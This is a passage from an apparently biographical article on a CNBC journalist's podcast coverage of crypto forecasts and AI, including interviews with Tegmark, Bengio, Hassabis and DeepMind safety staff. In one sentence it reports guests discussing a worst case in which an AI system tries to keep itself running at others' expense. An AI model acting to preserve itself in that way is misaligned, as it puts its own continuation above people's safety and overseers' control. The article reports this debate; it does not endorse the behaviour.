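In January Teng predicted that the crypto market could reach a new high within the year. In April Hoskinson argued that bitcoin could rise to $250,000. Bitcoin set a record of about $126,000 in October 2025, which fit Teng's forecast but was about half of Hoskinson's figure. Every guest in the six episodes worked for a company that gains when more people buy or use digital currencies. None was a critic or a regulator, so any opposing view had to come from Kharpal's questions.

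### How he has covered AI risk

On 4 February 2025, Kharpal devoted an episode to critics of the AI industry, including Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, whom he had met at Davos. Tegmark is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a pause in the development of advanced AI. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible.

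According to CNBC's notes, Tegmark feared that the world was moving towards AI that people could not control and that might threaten humanity's existence. Bengio had similar concerns. In their half-hour conversation, they discussed worst cases, such as an AI system that tried to keep itself running at the expense of others.

The first interview of the DeepMind season, released on 15 January 2026, was with Demis Hassabis, the AI laboratory's co-founder and chief executive. The notes do not make clear whether Kharpal, Kovach or both asked the questions. Hassabis set out a path to artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He thought current models still lacked good reasoning, planning and the ability to keep learning after training. He expected today's language models to merge with "world models", which learn to predict how an environment changes.

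Safety seems to have been a small part of that conversation. CNBC mentions it once in its summary, after product launches, scientific research and energy supply, as the question of how to expand AI "without cutting corners on safety". One podcast directory lists the interview as "How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely", but the title in another, "The Man Behind Google's AI Machine", fits the summary better.

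In the episode of 29 January, Dawn Bloxwich and Tom Lue, who lead work on safety and policy at DeepMind, discussed the question "Can we control AI?" They described how the company builds safeguards, works with regulators around the world and stress-tests its models by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses before the public does. Tegmark and Bengio had discussed much the same question a year earlier, though Tegmark's institute doubted that companies should be building the most advanced systems at all.

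Kharpal's podcast has presented both positions, but never in the same episode, so neither side has had to answer the other. All four guests in the DeepMind season worked for DeepMind, and nobody from an AI company joined the Davos conversation.

He has also covered risks closer to daily life. In late 2024 he and Chitty asked Brooke Hartley Moy, co-founder of the start-up Infactory, how to fix the mistakes and bias in AI answers. In April 2025 Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, spoke to him about bias and cybersecurity. That July, after layoffs at Microsoft, he, Kovach and the journalist Michal Lev-Ram discussed whether AI was already replacing workers.

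In the DeepMind season, Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, talked about cheating and accuracy in schools. She also cited an early trial in Northern Ireland of a product that DeepMind was promoting, in which teachers estimated that they saved about ten hours a week.

CNBC's notes attribute all the opinions on AI risk in these interviews to the guests. Kharpal comes closest to giving his own view in an undated City AM column, but that column is about AI and jobs, not whether people can keep advanced AI under control.
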